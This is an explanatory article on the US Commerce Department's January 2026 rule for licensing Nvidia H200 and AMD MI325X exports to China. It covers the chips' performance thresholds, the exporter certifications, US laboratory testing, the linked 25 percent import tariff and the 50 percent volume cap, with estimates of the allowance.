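# The license conditions on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X exports to China under the January 2026 rule

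## The January 2026 rule and how a license application works

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the United States decides whether companies may sell certain AI chips to China. The regulation was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive goods. Until January 15, 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse any request to sell these chips to China. Since that date, BIS weighs a request on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The rule covers the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and weaker chips. The H200 and MI325X are data-center processors for training and running AI models, designed by the American companies Nvidia, the market leader, and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), its smaller rival.

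An export license is a government's permission for a named seller to send a stated quantity of a stated item to a named recipient for a stated use. Most goods leave the United States without one. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, list the items, destinations and users for which an exporter needs a license. They also set the review policy, which is the standard officials apply to an application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless they see an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. The January rule changed only the review policy, so selling an H200 to a Chinese company without a license is still illegal.

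### From presumption of denial to case-by-case review

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first placed broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes their purpose as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier AI models, both military and civilian. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. The Trump administration halted exports of one of them, the H20, in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). The H200 is much stronger than the H20, and its computing power, as the EAR measures it, is more than three times the main control threshold.

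On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China with some conditions* (2026) quotes the announcement as saying the sales would take place "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security". The government did not make those conditions public until BIS released the rule on January 13, 2026. The rule took effect two days later, on publication in the Federal Register. BIS took no public comments beforehand, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from that requirement. The 25 percent payment took the form of a tariff on chips entering the United States.

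The administration gives both commercial and strategic reasons for allowing the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, made the strategic argument that if Chinese companies can buy American chips, Huawei and other Chinese designers have less reason to work harder to catch up.

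Critics reply that the US should withhold the chips themselves. Saif Khan, a technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that the rule would let about two million advanced chips into China, and compared that to all the computing power a typical leading US AI company owns. Khan also doubted that anyone could enforce the requirement that Chinese cloud providers screen their customers. Nvidia answered that such critics "are unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors" already under US restrictions. Much of this dispute depends on whether H200s would replace Huawei's chips in Chinese data centers or add to them, and the rule contains no test for that.

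### The two performance limits

A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP) is less than 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

TPP measures computing power. The EAR define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In a multiply-accumulate operation the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is the basic step of neural-network arithmetic. The factor of 2 follows the industry's habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. A manufacturer's figure in teraflops (trillions of such operations per second) already includes that factor, so in practice one multiplies the data-sheet figure by the bit length. Weighting by bit length stops a chip from scoring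 higher merely because it works with shorter numbers: a processor that runs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate gets the same TPP from either.

Nvidia's data sheet lists the H200 at 3,958 teraflops at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips over zeros in the data. The EAR count only dense operations, which the H200 performs at half that rate, or 1,979 teraflops. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, about three quarters of the limit. Using the sparse figure would give a TPP of 31,664, which exceeds the limit.

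AMD rates the MI325X at 2,614.9 teraflops for dense 8-bit operations, which gives a TPP of 20,919, just 81 points (0.4 percent) under the limit of 21,000. Throughput rises in proportion to clock speed, which peaks at 2,100 megahertz on this chip, so a version that ran nine megahertz faster would no longer qualify. BIS presumably chose the limit with the MI325X in mind, since it names the chip as an example of what the rule covers.

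Total DRAM bandwidth measures how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory. It often limits how fast a large model produces answers, because the processor has to fetch the model's parameters repeatedly. BIS counts all memory traffic toward the total, whether the memory shares a package with the processor (as high-bandwidth memory does) or sits elsewhere on the board. It excludes only memory that the chip reaches over its links to other devices, and only if the exporter has already counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. A designer therefore cannot keep memory traffic from being counted by moving the memory. Nvidia gives a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second (4,800 GB/s) for the H200, and AMD gives 6 terabytes per second (6,000 GB/s) for the MI325X.

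The table sets both chips beside the B200, from Nvidia's following generation, which exceeds both limits.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit rate (teraflops) | TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the 6,500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% |

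BIS also limits the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. The legal standing of this requirement is less clear, because it appears in the summary at the head of the rule but not in the paragraphs that amend the EAR. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's client memo, takes the requirement to exclude designs made solely for export. The omission makes little difference for those chips, because the rule ties Chinese volume to US volume and a chip with no US sales has a Chinese allowance of zero. It would matter for a chip that stayed under both limits but went on sale in the United States after January 15, 2026, because only the summary excludes such a chip.

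### Which sales qualify

The chips must ship from the United States, and the end user must be in China or Macau. For export-control purposes, China includes Hong Kong. Other sales of these chips to China, to Chinese-headquartered companies or to the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR) are still subject to the presumption of denial.

This shuts out several ordinary kinds of trade. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes both chips in Taiwan, but a shipment straight from Taiwan to Shanghai is not an export from the United States, so the chips have to go to the United States first. A distributor in a third country that holds H200s and wants to send them to China would need a reexport license and would face the presumption of denial. The same applies to a Chinese buyer that wants to pass chips to another Chinese company, which the EAR call an in-country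 transfer.

Sales to Chinese companies abroad stay under the old policy too. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent company, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would still presume denial even if the chip met every technical limit. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that they need a license to sell to such customers in any country. That requirement dates from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). A Chinese cloud company now has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, even though US officials might find it easier to visit the one in Singapore.

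BIS had to amend two provisions to make the policy work. Section 742.6 requires licenses for these chips for reasons of regional stability, while section 744.23 requires them based on who will use the chips and for what, such as in supercomputers. If BIS had changed only section 742.6, an application could have qualified for case-by-case review under that section but still faced a presumption of denial under section 744.23.

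### An application from filing to decision

Suppose a US exporter wants to send 5,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. It files through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, and gives the usual details of the parties, the item, the quantity and the end use. To have the application reviewed case by case, it must also supply the certifications in a new paragraph, (dd), of the EAR's special application requirements. There are nine of them, in paragraph (dd)(1). The exporter must:

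1. report how many units of the chip US commercial customers have received for use in the United States, state the chip's performance specifications and peak power consumption, and explain any change in them since launch;
2. certify, with supporting data, that the exports will not delay orders from US customers or divert chip-factory capacity that would otherwise serve them;
3. supply evidence that exports to China and Macau come to no more than 50 percent of the US volume of the same chip, reckoned in aggregate TPP;
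4. confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, that no party to the deal is on the Entity List (the US list of foreign organizations that may not receive controlled goods without a license) or under certain sanctions, and that no barred party will get remote access;
5. obtain and submit a description of the Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures by which the ultimate consignee, here the Shanghai company, keeps out forbidden users;
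6. list any intended remote end users, meaning customers who would rent the chips over a network, if they or their parent companies are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela;
7. verify, if the consignee rents out computing power, that it complies with the fourth item, will not hand model weights (the trained parameters of an AI model) to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, and will not give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips;
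8. describe the consignee's physical security;
9. confirm that an independent US laboratory will review every shipment before export, and give its name and address.

The standard of proof varies by item. BIS wants supporting data on supply and evidence on volume, but it accepts a description of customer screening and physical security. Paragraph (dd) sets no minimum for these measures, so reviewers have to judge whether, for example, a fence and a guard are enough. BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 additional applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total. This is about 17 minutes per application, which can hardly include the time needed to collect a Chinese cloud provider's customer list.

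The exporter does not need to have all of this ready when it files. Under paragraph (dd), an application avoids the presumption of denial if it comes with the certification "or a commitment to submit the certificate prior to export". This makes sense for the laboratory's findings, since the chips may not exist yet, but the wording covers the other certifications too. Officials could therefore approve a license before receiving the account of the consignee's KYC procedures, which might arrive shortly before the chips ship. Paragraph (dd) does not provide for a second decision at that point, although BIS reserves the right to check the certifications by any method and could add another approval step to the license. Late submission is also awkward for the first and third certifications, which call for figures as of the time of the application. An exporter who certifies months later has to use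 figures from the filing date, even though the ratio of Chinese to US shipments may have changed since then.

A submitted application follows the ordinary licensing procedure under part 750 of the EAR and Executive Order 12981 of 1995. BIS has nine days to refer it to other departments, normally Defense, State and Energy, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the Commerce Department official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to a more senior committee, which decides by majority vote, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, excluding some periods, such as the time an applicant takes to answer questions. If BIS intends to deny the application, it must tell the applicant why and allow 20 days for a reply.

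This procedure gives senior officials a lot of discretion. The Information, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals. An outsider can't tell from the rule how thorough or quick the case-by-case review of an application was. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by mid-July 2026 BIS had licensed a widening group of buyers, while deliveries remained negligible.

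After approval, the laboratory must still test a sample from the shipment and certify that the chips match the application. The exporter must file that certificate in SNAP-R before shipping the 5,000 chips.

### Conditions of the rule and terms of a license

Rule conditions, such as the 50 percent cap, are requirements an applicant must meet to qualify for case-by-case review, whereas license terms are obligations that BIS writes into an individual license.

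Meeting every condition in the rule removes the presumption of denial, but officials may still refuse a license because they distrust the customer or for a broader foreign policy reason. If an application fails a condition, the presumption of denial applies, though BIS can in principle still approve it.

BIS can add license terms that go beyond the rule, such as regular reports or inspections at the data center. Under part 750, the exporter must give these terms in writing to the parties they apply to, which is one way an obligation can reach the Chinese buyer. A license authorizes only the transaction described in the application and its supporting documents, so the exporter's certifications help determine what it may later do. The Export Control Reform Act keeps licensing information confidential unless the government finds that release is in the national interest. A newspaper report that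 Nvidia "must" do something in China may therefore refer to a public rule condition or to a license term that only the parties and the government have read.

Paragraph (dd) places nearly every duty on the exporter. The exporter obtains the description of KYC procedures, compiles the list of remote users, describes the security of a building it does not own and confirms that the use is not military. The laboratory has its own task, but the exporter hires it and files its certificate. The Chinese buyer signs no undertaking to the US government under this paragraph. News summaries tend to be unclear about who has which obligations. Reuters presented the security procedures and the ban on military use as obligations of the Chinese customers. BIS itself told the press that applicants must show that the Chinese purchaser "has adopted export compliance procedures".

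Holding the exporter responsible is practical because BIS can fine an American company or deny its next application, but has much less power over a data center in Shanghai. The buyer also has legal duties, since the EAR still apply to the chip abroad and forbid reselling it there without a license. But the exporter ends up vouching for a foreign customer's future conduct, largely on that customer's word. Morgan Lewis warns its clients that a buyer's assurances will not protect an exporter who had other reasons to suspect they were false.

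### The text as of December 2026

The conditions appear to stand as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published them in January. The only amendment that might have changed them is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, and amends ten parts of the EAR, including the two that contain the review policy and paragraph (dd). BIS's summary lists four changes: a license requirement for chips going to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, a license requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), tighter presumptions for chip factories and packagers, and the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. The summary doesn't mention a change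 to the January policy, and the repeal alone would explain the amendments to both parts, because the AI Diffusion Rule had added provisions to each. But the summary is not the amending text, so an exporter preparing an application now should work from the current EAR rather than the January document.

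## Laboratory testing in the United States before shipment

In the last of the nine certifications, the exporter promises that an independent US laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves for China. No other condition requires someone outside the deal to examine the goods. The requirement also costs the exporter a lot of money because the chips come from Taiwan and must enter the United States for the test, where the importer owes a 25 percent tariff that President Trump set on January 14, 2026. Some analysts suspect that collecting this tariff was one reason for requiring the test.

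### From declaration to certificate

The exporter first declares five specifications in the license application. The rule limits only TPP and total DRAM bandwidth. The other three help identify the product, which matters because BIS compares Chinese sales with US sales of the same product. The table shows what an exporter of H200s would declare, based on Nvidia's data sheet for the version used in large servers.

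| Specification | What it measures | H200 | Must the lab be able to confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Computing power | 15,832 | Yes |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | Speed of data exchange with memory | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Two-way data rate over all links that leave the chip's package | 1,028 GB/s | Yes |
| Copackaged DRAM capacity | Memory in the same package as the processor | 141 GB | Yes |
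| Peak power at maximum TPP | Electricity use at full speed | 700 watts | Not listed |

Once the chips are in the United States, the laboratory picks a representative sample to test, which the Bureau of Industry and Security allows in the rule's preamble instead of testing every chip. The laboratory checks that the chips are at or below the declared figures and gives the exporter a certificate. The exporter must file the certificate through SNAP-R before the shipment may leave.

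"At or below" makes each declared figure a ceiling, so a chip that performs worse than its specification should pass. The same paragraph of the rule, however, also requires the laboratory to certify that the declared capabilities "are accurate", and a chip that runs at 90 percent of its declared speed would not meet that standard. BIS presumably cares only about chips that are too powerful. If so, an exporter might overstate its figures to leave room for a better chip. But the same five figures determine which US sales count toward the exporter's Chinese allowance, so an exporter whose figures match no chip on the US market would have no allowance.

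### Who may run the test

A testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing in US customs territory. No company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it, directly or through an ultimate parent. It may hold no ownership or financial stake in the exporter, the ultimate consignee or any other party to the deal, and it may gain nothing from the export except its testing fee. It also needs the expertise to confirm the four technical figures.

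The binding text is looser than BIS's description of it. In the preamble, BIS writes that laboratories must be "free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers", but paragraph (dd) only forbids a laboratory from having a stake in the parties or benefiting from the export itself. A laboratory that earned most of its income from other work for Nvidia would have a tie to a manufacturer, yet it would not clearly break the binding text. Paragraph (dd) forbids the laboratory from owning part of the exporter but does not mention the exporter owning part of the laboratory. BIS would probably reject that arrangement as in-house testing. A US laboratory with a European parent company seems to be acceptable.

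The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, so a strict laboratory may lose the client. Company audits have the same weakness.

BIS's main power over laboratories is to revoke their qualification, which it can do at any time and for any reason by sending a letter to an exporter or posting a notice on its website. Every exporter working with that laboratory then faces a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case review until it tells BIS that it has chosen another qualified laboratory. Paragraph (dd) doesn't explain what happens to licenses that BIS has already granted. They would presumably stay in force, but the exporter would still need a certificate from a qualified laboratory before shipping. If all exporters relied on one laboratory, revoking its qualification could temporarily stop these exports.

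The exporter decides whether a laboratory meets the criteria and need not name it to BIS until shortly before export. Paragraph (dd) contains no procedure for approving laboratories in advance, and BIS doesn't require accreditation by an outside body. BIS can, however, revoke a laboratory's qualification.

### Sample size, method and custody

BIS sets no sample size. This hardly matters if someone labels a whole shipment of stronger chips as H200s, because testing a single chip would expose the fraud. It matters more if someone hides a few stronger chips among many real H200s. When a fraction *f* of a large shipment consists of the wrong chips, a random sample of *n* chips contains at least one of them with a probability of about

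1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 H200s on their way to the Shanghai cloud company are actually more powerful chips. A random sample of five chips would have about a 5 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 50 would raise that chance to about 40 percent, and a sample of about 290 would raise it to 95 percent. BIS does not define "representative", so a laboratory might defend any of these sample sizes.

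BIS doesn't prescribe a test method, and TPP is awkward to test because it is a theoretical maximum. Real programs don't reach it, partly because a chip slows down to stay within its power limit. A laboratory that times 8-bit calculations on an H200 will therefore measure less than the official 1,979 teraflops. To confirm the official figure, it has to multiply the number of arithmetic units by the operations each performs per clock cycle and by the maximum clock speed. It can measure the clock speed, but it probably depends on the manufacturer's documentation for the other two numbers. Under the EAR, the theoretical maximum is in any case assumed to be the highest figure the manufacturer advertises.

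This approach works well enough for the H200, which is far below the limit. The MI325X is only 0.4 percent below it, and an ordinary speed test is unlikely to be that precise. The laboratory would have to determine the chip's maximum clock speed to within a few megahertz. If firmware (software built into the chip) sets that maximum, the laboratory would also need to find out whether a customer could raise it later, which BIS does not ask it to do.

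The rule also leaves gaps after the test. Paragraph (dd) does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers or seal the crates, so someone could swap chips between the laboratory and the airport. A laboratory that finds a discrepancy has no duty to tell BIS, and an exporter who is refused a certificate could try a different laboratory. BIS could close any of these gaps with license terms.

### What a test can detect

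A competent laboratory can easily tell one model from another. A B200 passed off as an H200 would have more than twice the computing power of a real H200 and two-thirds more memory bandwidth. The test should also detect an improved H200 with extra memory or faster links for combining chips into large clusters. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accept that the test adds an independent check on technical capabilities, although they consider the conditions in general "almost entirely unenforceable".

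Laboratory testing cannot show who will use a chip or for what, because an H200 gives the same test results whether it will train a weather model or a targeting system for the Chinese army. Testing also does not stop a legitimate buyer from passing real H200s to someone else. It guards against a stronger chip being shipped under a false name, but that risk is arguably small when Nvidia itself is the exporter, since it would jeopardize all its future licenses. Independent testing is more useful when a distributor or server maker handles the chips along the way.

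In its press release of January 13, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the test more broadly than the rule does. BIS said the testing was "to verify [the product's] performance and security", but paragraph (dd) covers only "technical capabilities and functions". The laboratory does not have to look for hidden means of access or for flaws that a hacker could use, and it has no role in securing the customer's data center. BIS also told the press that applicants must show that the product "has undergone" testing, but the rule lets an applicant promise a test and arrange it after BIS has approved the license.

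The test could still cover security features, because the laboratory certifies whatever capabilities and functions the application describes. CNAS recommends that BIS require location verification, which would help the agency notice when chips move to a forbidden site. CNAS also reports that Nvidia has developed technology that could begin to provide this verification. If BIS required the feature and the exporter declared it in the application, the laboratory would have to confirm that it works.

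### The 25 percent tariff

President Trump imposed the tariff in Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He acted under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff took effect on January 15, the same day as the BIS rule.

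The proclamation names neither China nor any chip. It defines the taxable chips by two narrow ranges:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with total DRAM bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. This range covers the H200.
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with total DRAM bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. This range covers the MI325X.

*Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), a client note from the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, quotes a White House fact sheet that names both the H200 and the MI325X. CNAS found no other chip that falls under both the BIS rule and the tariff. Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, has the same computing power but slower memory, so an exporter would have to bring it to the United States for testing but would not owe the 25 percent tariff.

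The duty also applies to any article that contains one of these chips and falls under one of three customs headings for computers and their parts. An importer that brings in a server with eight H200s pays 25 percent on the whole server, including its ordinary processors and memory. This gives exporters a reason to import the chips alone and assemble the servers later.

Most American uses are exempt from the tariff: US data centers, repairs and research in the United States, startups, the public sector, and consumer and industrial products outside data centers. The commerce secretary can add other uses that strengthen the US technology supply chain. The data center exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. An established company with a smaller data center would have to claim another exemption, perhaps research, or pay the tariff. White & Case's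 *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that importers received no instructions on how to prove an exempt use. For similar exemptions, customs officials require documents showing what became of the goods.

Companies that import goods only to send them abroad again can usually avoid most customs duty, but the government has closed the two most obvious ways to do so:

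- **Refunds.** An importer that reexports goods can normally recover up to 99 percent of the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules this out.
- **Foreign-trade zones.** These are sites on US soil where companies can store and handle foreign goods without paying duty unless the goods go on into the American market. A laboratory in a zone could have tested the chips and sent them on to China duty-free. But customs law treats goods in a zone as outside the customs territory, and BIS requires the testing to take place inside it.

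The proclamation keeps the special provisions in chapter 98 of the tariff schedule, one of which lets importers bring in goods temporarily without duty if they are solely for testing. This may exempt some chips from the tariff, but the provision excludes goods imported for sale, which probably disqualifies chips that already have a buyer in China. Nvidia expects every H200 it ships under its licenses to incur the tariff.

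### The ban on export taxes

Charging exporters directly for the 25 percent share that Trump had announced in December 2025 would have been legally difficult, because Article I of the US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court applies this ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor tax of 0.125 percent on the value of exported cargo because a charge based on value was a tax, not a fee for using the port. A 25 percent charge would be unlikely to fare better. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids BIS from charging a fee for processing license applications.

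An import tariff avoids both obstacles, but only if the chips are imported. CNAS suggests that the testing requirement "might plausibly function as a workaround" because it forces chips on their way from Taiwan to China to stop in the United States, where the government can tax them as imports. White & Case likewise concludes that the tariff appears to carry out Trump's December announcement.

The details of the two documents support this reading. The tariff applies to the two chips that BIS named in its rule, at the rate Trump had announced, and exempts most of the chips that stay in the country. The requirement to test in the customs territory also suggests it, because BIS could supervise a laboratory in a foreign-trade zone just as easily, but chips tested there would bring in no tariff revenue. However, the drafter may have used the phrase "customs territory" out of habit. The denial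 of refunds is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government also denies them under its section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminum.

In the proclamation, the government justifies the tariff as a response to dependence on foreign chips and does not mention exports. The commerce secretary had found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, and that this dependence threatens national security. The tariff is meant to encourage domestic production, while the exemptions spare companies that are building up the American technology industry. The tariff is also the first step in a plan that may lead to wider semiconductor tariffs. This argument is a weak explanation of the duty, which mainly taxes chips that spend a few days in an American laboratory and then go to China, because those chips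 do not make the United States more dependent on foreign supply.

A better argument for requiring the test in the United States is that BIS can question, visit and disqualify an American laboratory more easily than one in Taiwan. BIS also requires testing for the H100 and other chips outside the tariff, so it must have had some purpose besides revenue, unless it never expected to license those chips. CNAS assumes that the government will license only chips on which it collects the tariff.

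A court would probably ask whether the duty falls on chips because they are being exported. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese made for export because the same tax applied to cheese for sale at home. The government could argue that the chip tariff is also general, because it is due when a chip enters the country and some American buyers would have to pay it too. A challenger would answer that the exemptions leave few such buyers. The challenger's argument seems stronger on substance, but judges have traditionally given presidents wide latitude under section 232. The companies that pay the tariff would be the natural plaintiffs, but they also need licenses from the government.

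The method works only for chips made abroad. If a manufacturer produced H200s in Arizona, the exporter could have them tested and sent to China without paying import duty.

### What the duty costs Nvidia

Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the H200. At an illustrative price of $25,000 per chip, a shipment of 5,000 chips to Shanghai would be worth $125 million, and a 25 percent duty on the selling price would be $31.25 million. To keep $25,000 per chip after the duty, the exporter would have to charge $33,333, a third more.

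The government may receive less than a quarter of the price the Chinese customer pays. Customs officials assess duty on the value of the goods when they enter the United States, and a company that moves chips between its own subsidiaries may declare less than the final customer pays. If the exporter declared $18,000 for a chip that it sold for $25,000, and customs officials accepted this, the 25 percent duty would be $4,500, or 18 percent of the selling price.

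Nvidia has described the arrangement to its investors twice in 2026. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 25, 2026, says that the government granted the company a license in February for small amounts of H200s. Like the rule, the license required "an inspection process in the United States" before any shipment, so the chips would incur the 25 percent tariff on entry. Nvidia had earned nothing under the license at that point.

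In its report for the quarter to July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) said that it had shipped a fraction of what its licenses allowed. It had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and did not expect to do so in future. So far, the government's 25 percent has therefore come out of Nvidia's profits. Nvidia can probably afford this. Its gross margin across all products was 75 percent, so it spent about $25 to make and deliver $100 worth of goods. If the H200 has a similar margin, a $25 duty would reduce the gross profit on a $100 sale from $75 to $50.

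Nvidia reported that shipments of H200-generation data-center products to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter. If the declared customs value of these shipments matched the revenue from them, the duty was less than about $223 million.

Neither of Nvidia's reports identifies the laboratory. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. BIS requires a certificate before any export, so some laboratory had presumably certified chips by then. Nvidia blames the low volume on restrictions by the Chinese government and does not mention delays in testing. Too few chips have shipped to show whether the laboratories could keep up with large orders.

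## The 50 percent cap on volume

The third certification limits how many chips an exporter can send, since laboratory testing only limits how powerful each chip may be. The exporter must give BIS evidence that, for the product in its application, the total computing power exported to China and Macau will be no more than half of what US customers have received for use in the United States. The US count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the country to the date of the application.

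### The formula and its two wordings

For a single product, the limit is

E × TPP ≤ 0.5 × U × TPP

where E is the number of units exported to China and Macau, and U is the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Both sides contain the same TPP, which cancels, so E can be at most half of U. If US customers have received 1,000,000 units, exporters may send 500,000 to China.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the cap as 50 percent of "the total product shipped" for US use, which reads as a count of units. This gives the same result as the binding text if every unit has the same TPP. But Nvidia sells two versions of the H200, one for large servers with a TPP of 15,832 and the H200 NVL for ordinary servers with a TPP of 13,364. Suppose US customers had bought 1,000,000 of the faster version and 500,000 of the slower one. If BIS counted units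 of "the H200", Nvidia could send China 750,000 of the faster version. If it counted TPP, the limit would be about 711,000. BIS would more likely treat the versions as separate products, because paragraph (dd) identifies a product by its five declared specifications and the two versions differ in peak power as well as TPP. Nvidia could then export 500,000 of the faster version and 250,000 of the slower one.

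The binding text and the preamble could also give different results if one application covered several products. The binding text adds up the TPP of "the AI commodities described in the license application". An exporter that listed the H100 and the H200 together might argue that it could use the H100's share of the cap for H200s, which have the same TPP but faster memory, and so roughly double the number of H200s it could send. The argument is weak, because the binding text compares exports with US shipments of "the same" commodities and the preamble limits each product separately, but BIS could have prevented it with clearer drafting.

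### What the cap counts

The cap counts past US sales, so the whole allowance for the H200 was available on January 15, 2026, when the policy took effect. The allowance is a lifetime total, with no new quota each year. Once exporters have used it up, they can send China one more H200 for every two that US customers buy.

US customers now buy very few H200s. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts combined sales of the H100 and H200 outside China at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s for American data centers, they would have raised the number of chips that could be exported to China by only 11,500.

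The 50 percent cap excludes models designed only for China, as Tom's Hardware also noted. An H200 with altered specifications would also start with an export allowance of zero if BIS regarded it as a new product.

The cap is based on the number of chips shipped, regardless of what happens to them later. If American data centers scrapped half of their H200s, the Chinese allowance would stay the same, and China could eventually have more working H200s than the United States. The cap also doesn't depend on America's total computing power, so US companies could buy millions of B200s without increasing China's H200 allowance. BIS writes that the conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", but a ratio based on one aging chip is a crude way to do that.

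### Estimates of the allowance

Nvidia has never published separate sales figures for the H200 and the H100, which together make up most of its Hopper generation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates their combined sales by dividing Nvidia's revenue among its chip models and dividing each share by the chip's likely price. It estimates that Nvidia sold 4.3 million Hoppers outside China through October 2025. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia at the time, put the number at four million.

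Egan and Sanders of CNAS used Epoch AI's data in January 2026 to work out the Chinese allowance:

1. The H200 came into commercial use only in the second quarter of 2024, so they attribute about 2 million of the 4.3 million Hoppers to it.
2. The United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2025, and other countries outside China had 11.5 percent. The US share of the non-Chinese total was therefore about 87 percent, which they round to 85.
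3. Applying that share to 2 million H200s gives 1.7 million for US use. Half of that is 850,000.
4. AMD had sold MI325Xs with the computing power of 97,000 H200s. The same steps add about 41,000, for a total of roughly 890,000 H200-equivalents, each being the computing power of one H200.

CNAS estimates that the total would rise to 2.3 million H200-equivalents if BIS licensed every chip the rule makes eligible. Most of the increase would come from the H100, whose allowance would be about 980,000 chips on the same assumptions. Saif Khan, the former Biden official, was probably counting all eligible chips when he spoke of two million.

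The result depends on two uncertain figures, the number of H200s sold and the share that went to the United States. The table shows the allowance for a range of both.

| H200s sold worldwide | 65% in the US | 75% in the US | 85% in the US | 95% in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 487,500 | 562,500 | 637,500 | 712,500 |
| 2.0 million | 650,000 | 750,000 | 850,000 | 950,000 |
| 2.5 million | 812,500 | 937,500 | 1,062,500 | 1,187,500 |

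With 2 million chips sold, each percentage point of US share adds 10,000 chips to the cap. In March 2026, IFP assumed slightly higher sales and a US share of 75 percent, which gave 787,500 H200s and 29,600 MI325Xs. It put the ceiling at about one million chips to allow for higher sales or a higher US share. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* also gives about one million H200s, because it treats all 2 million as US sales.

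CNAS's share seems the most suitable of the three. IFP's 75 percent is a share of the world's AI computing power, including China's, but Nvidia could not legally sell H200s in China before 2026. However, both think tanks apply a figure for AI chips in general to one model, and H200 buyers may have been distributed differently. The split between H100s and H200s is even more doubtful, because both think tanks simply assign about half of the Hoppers to each.

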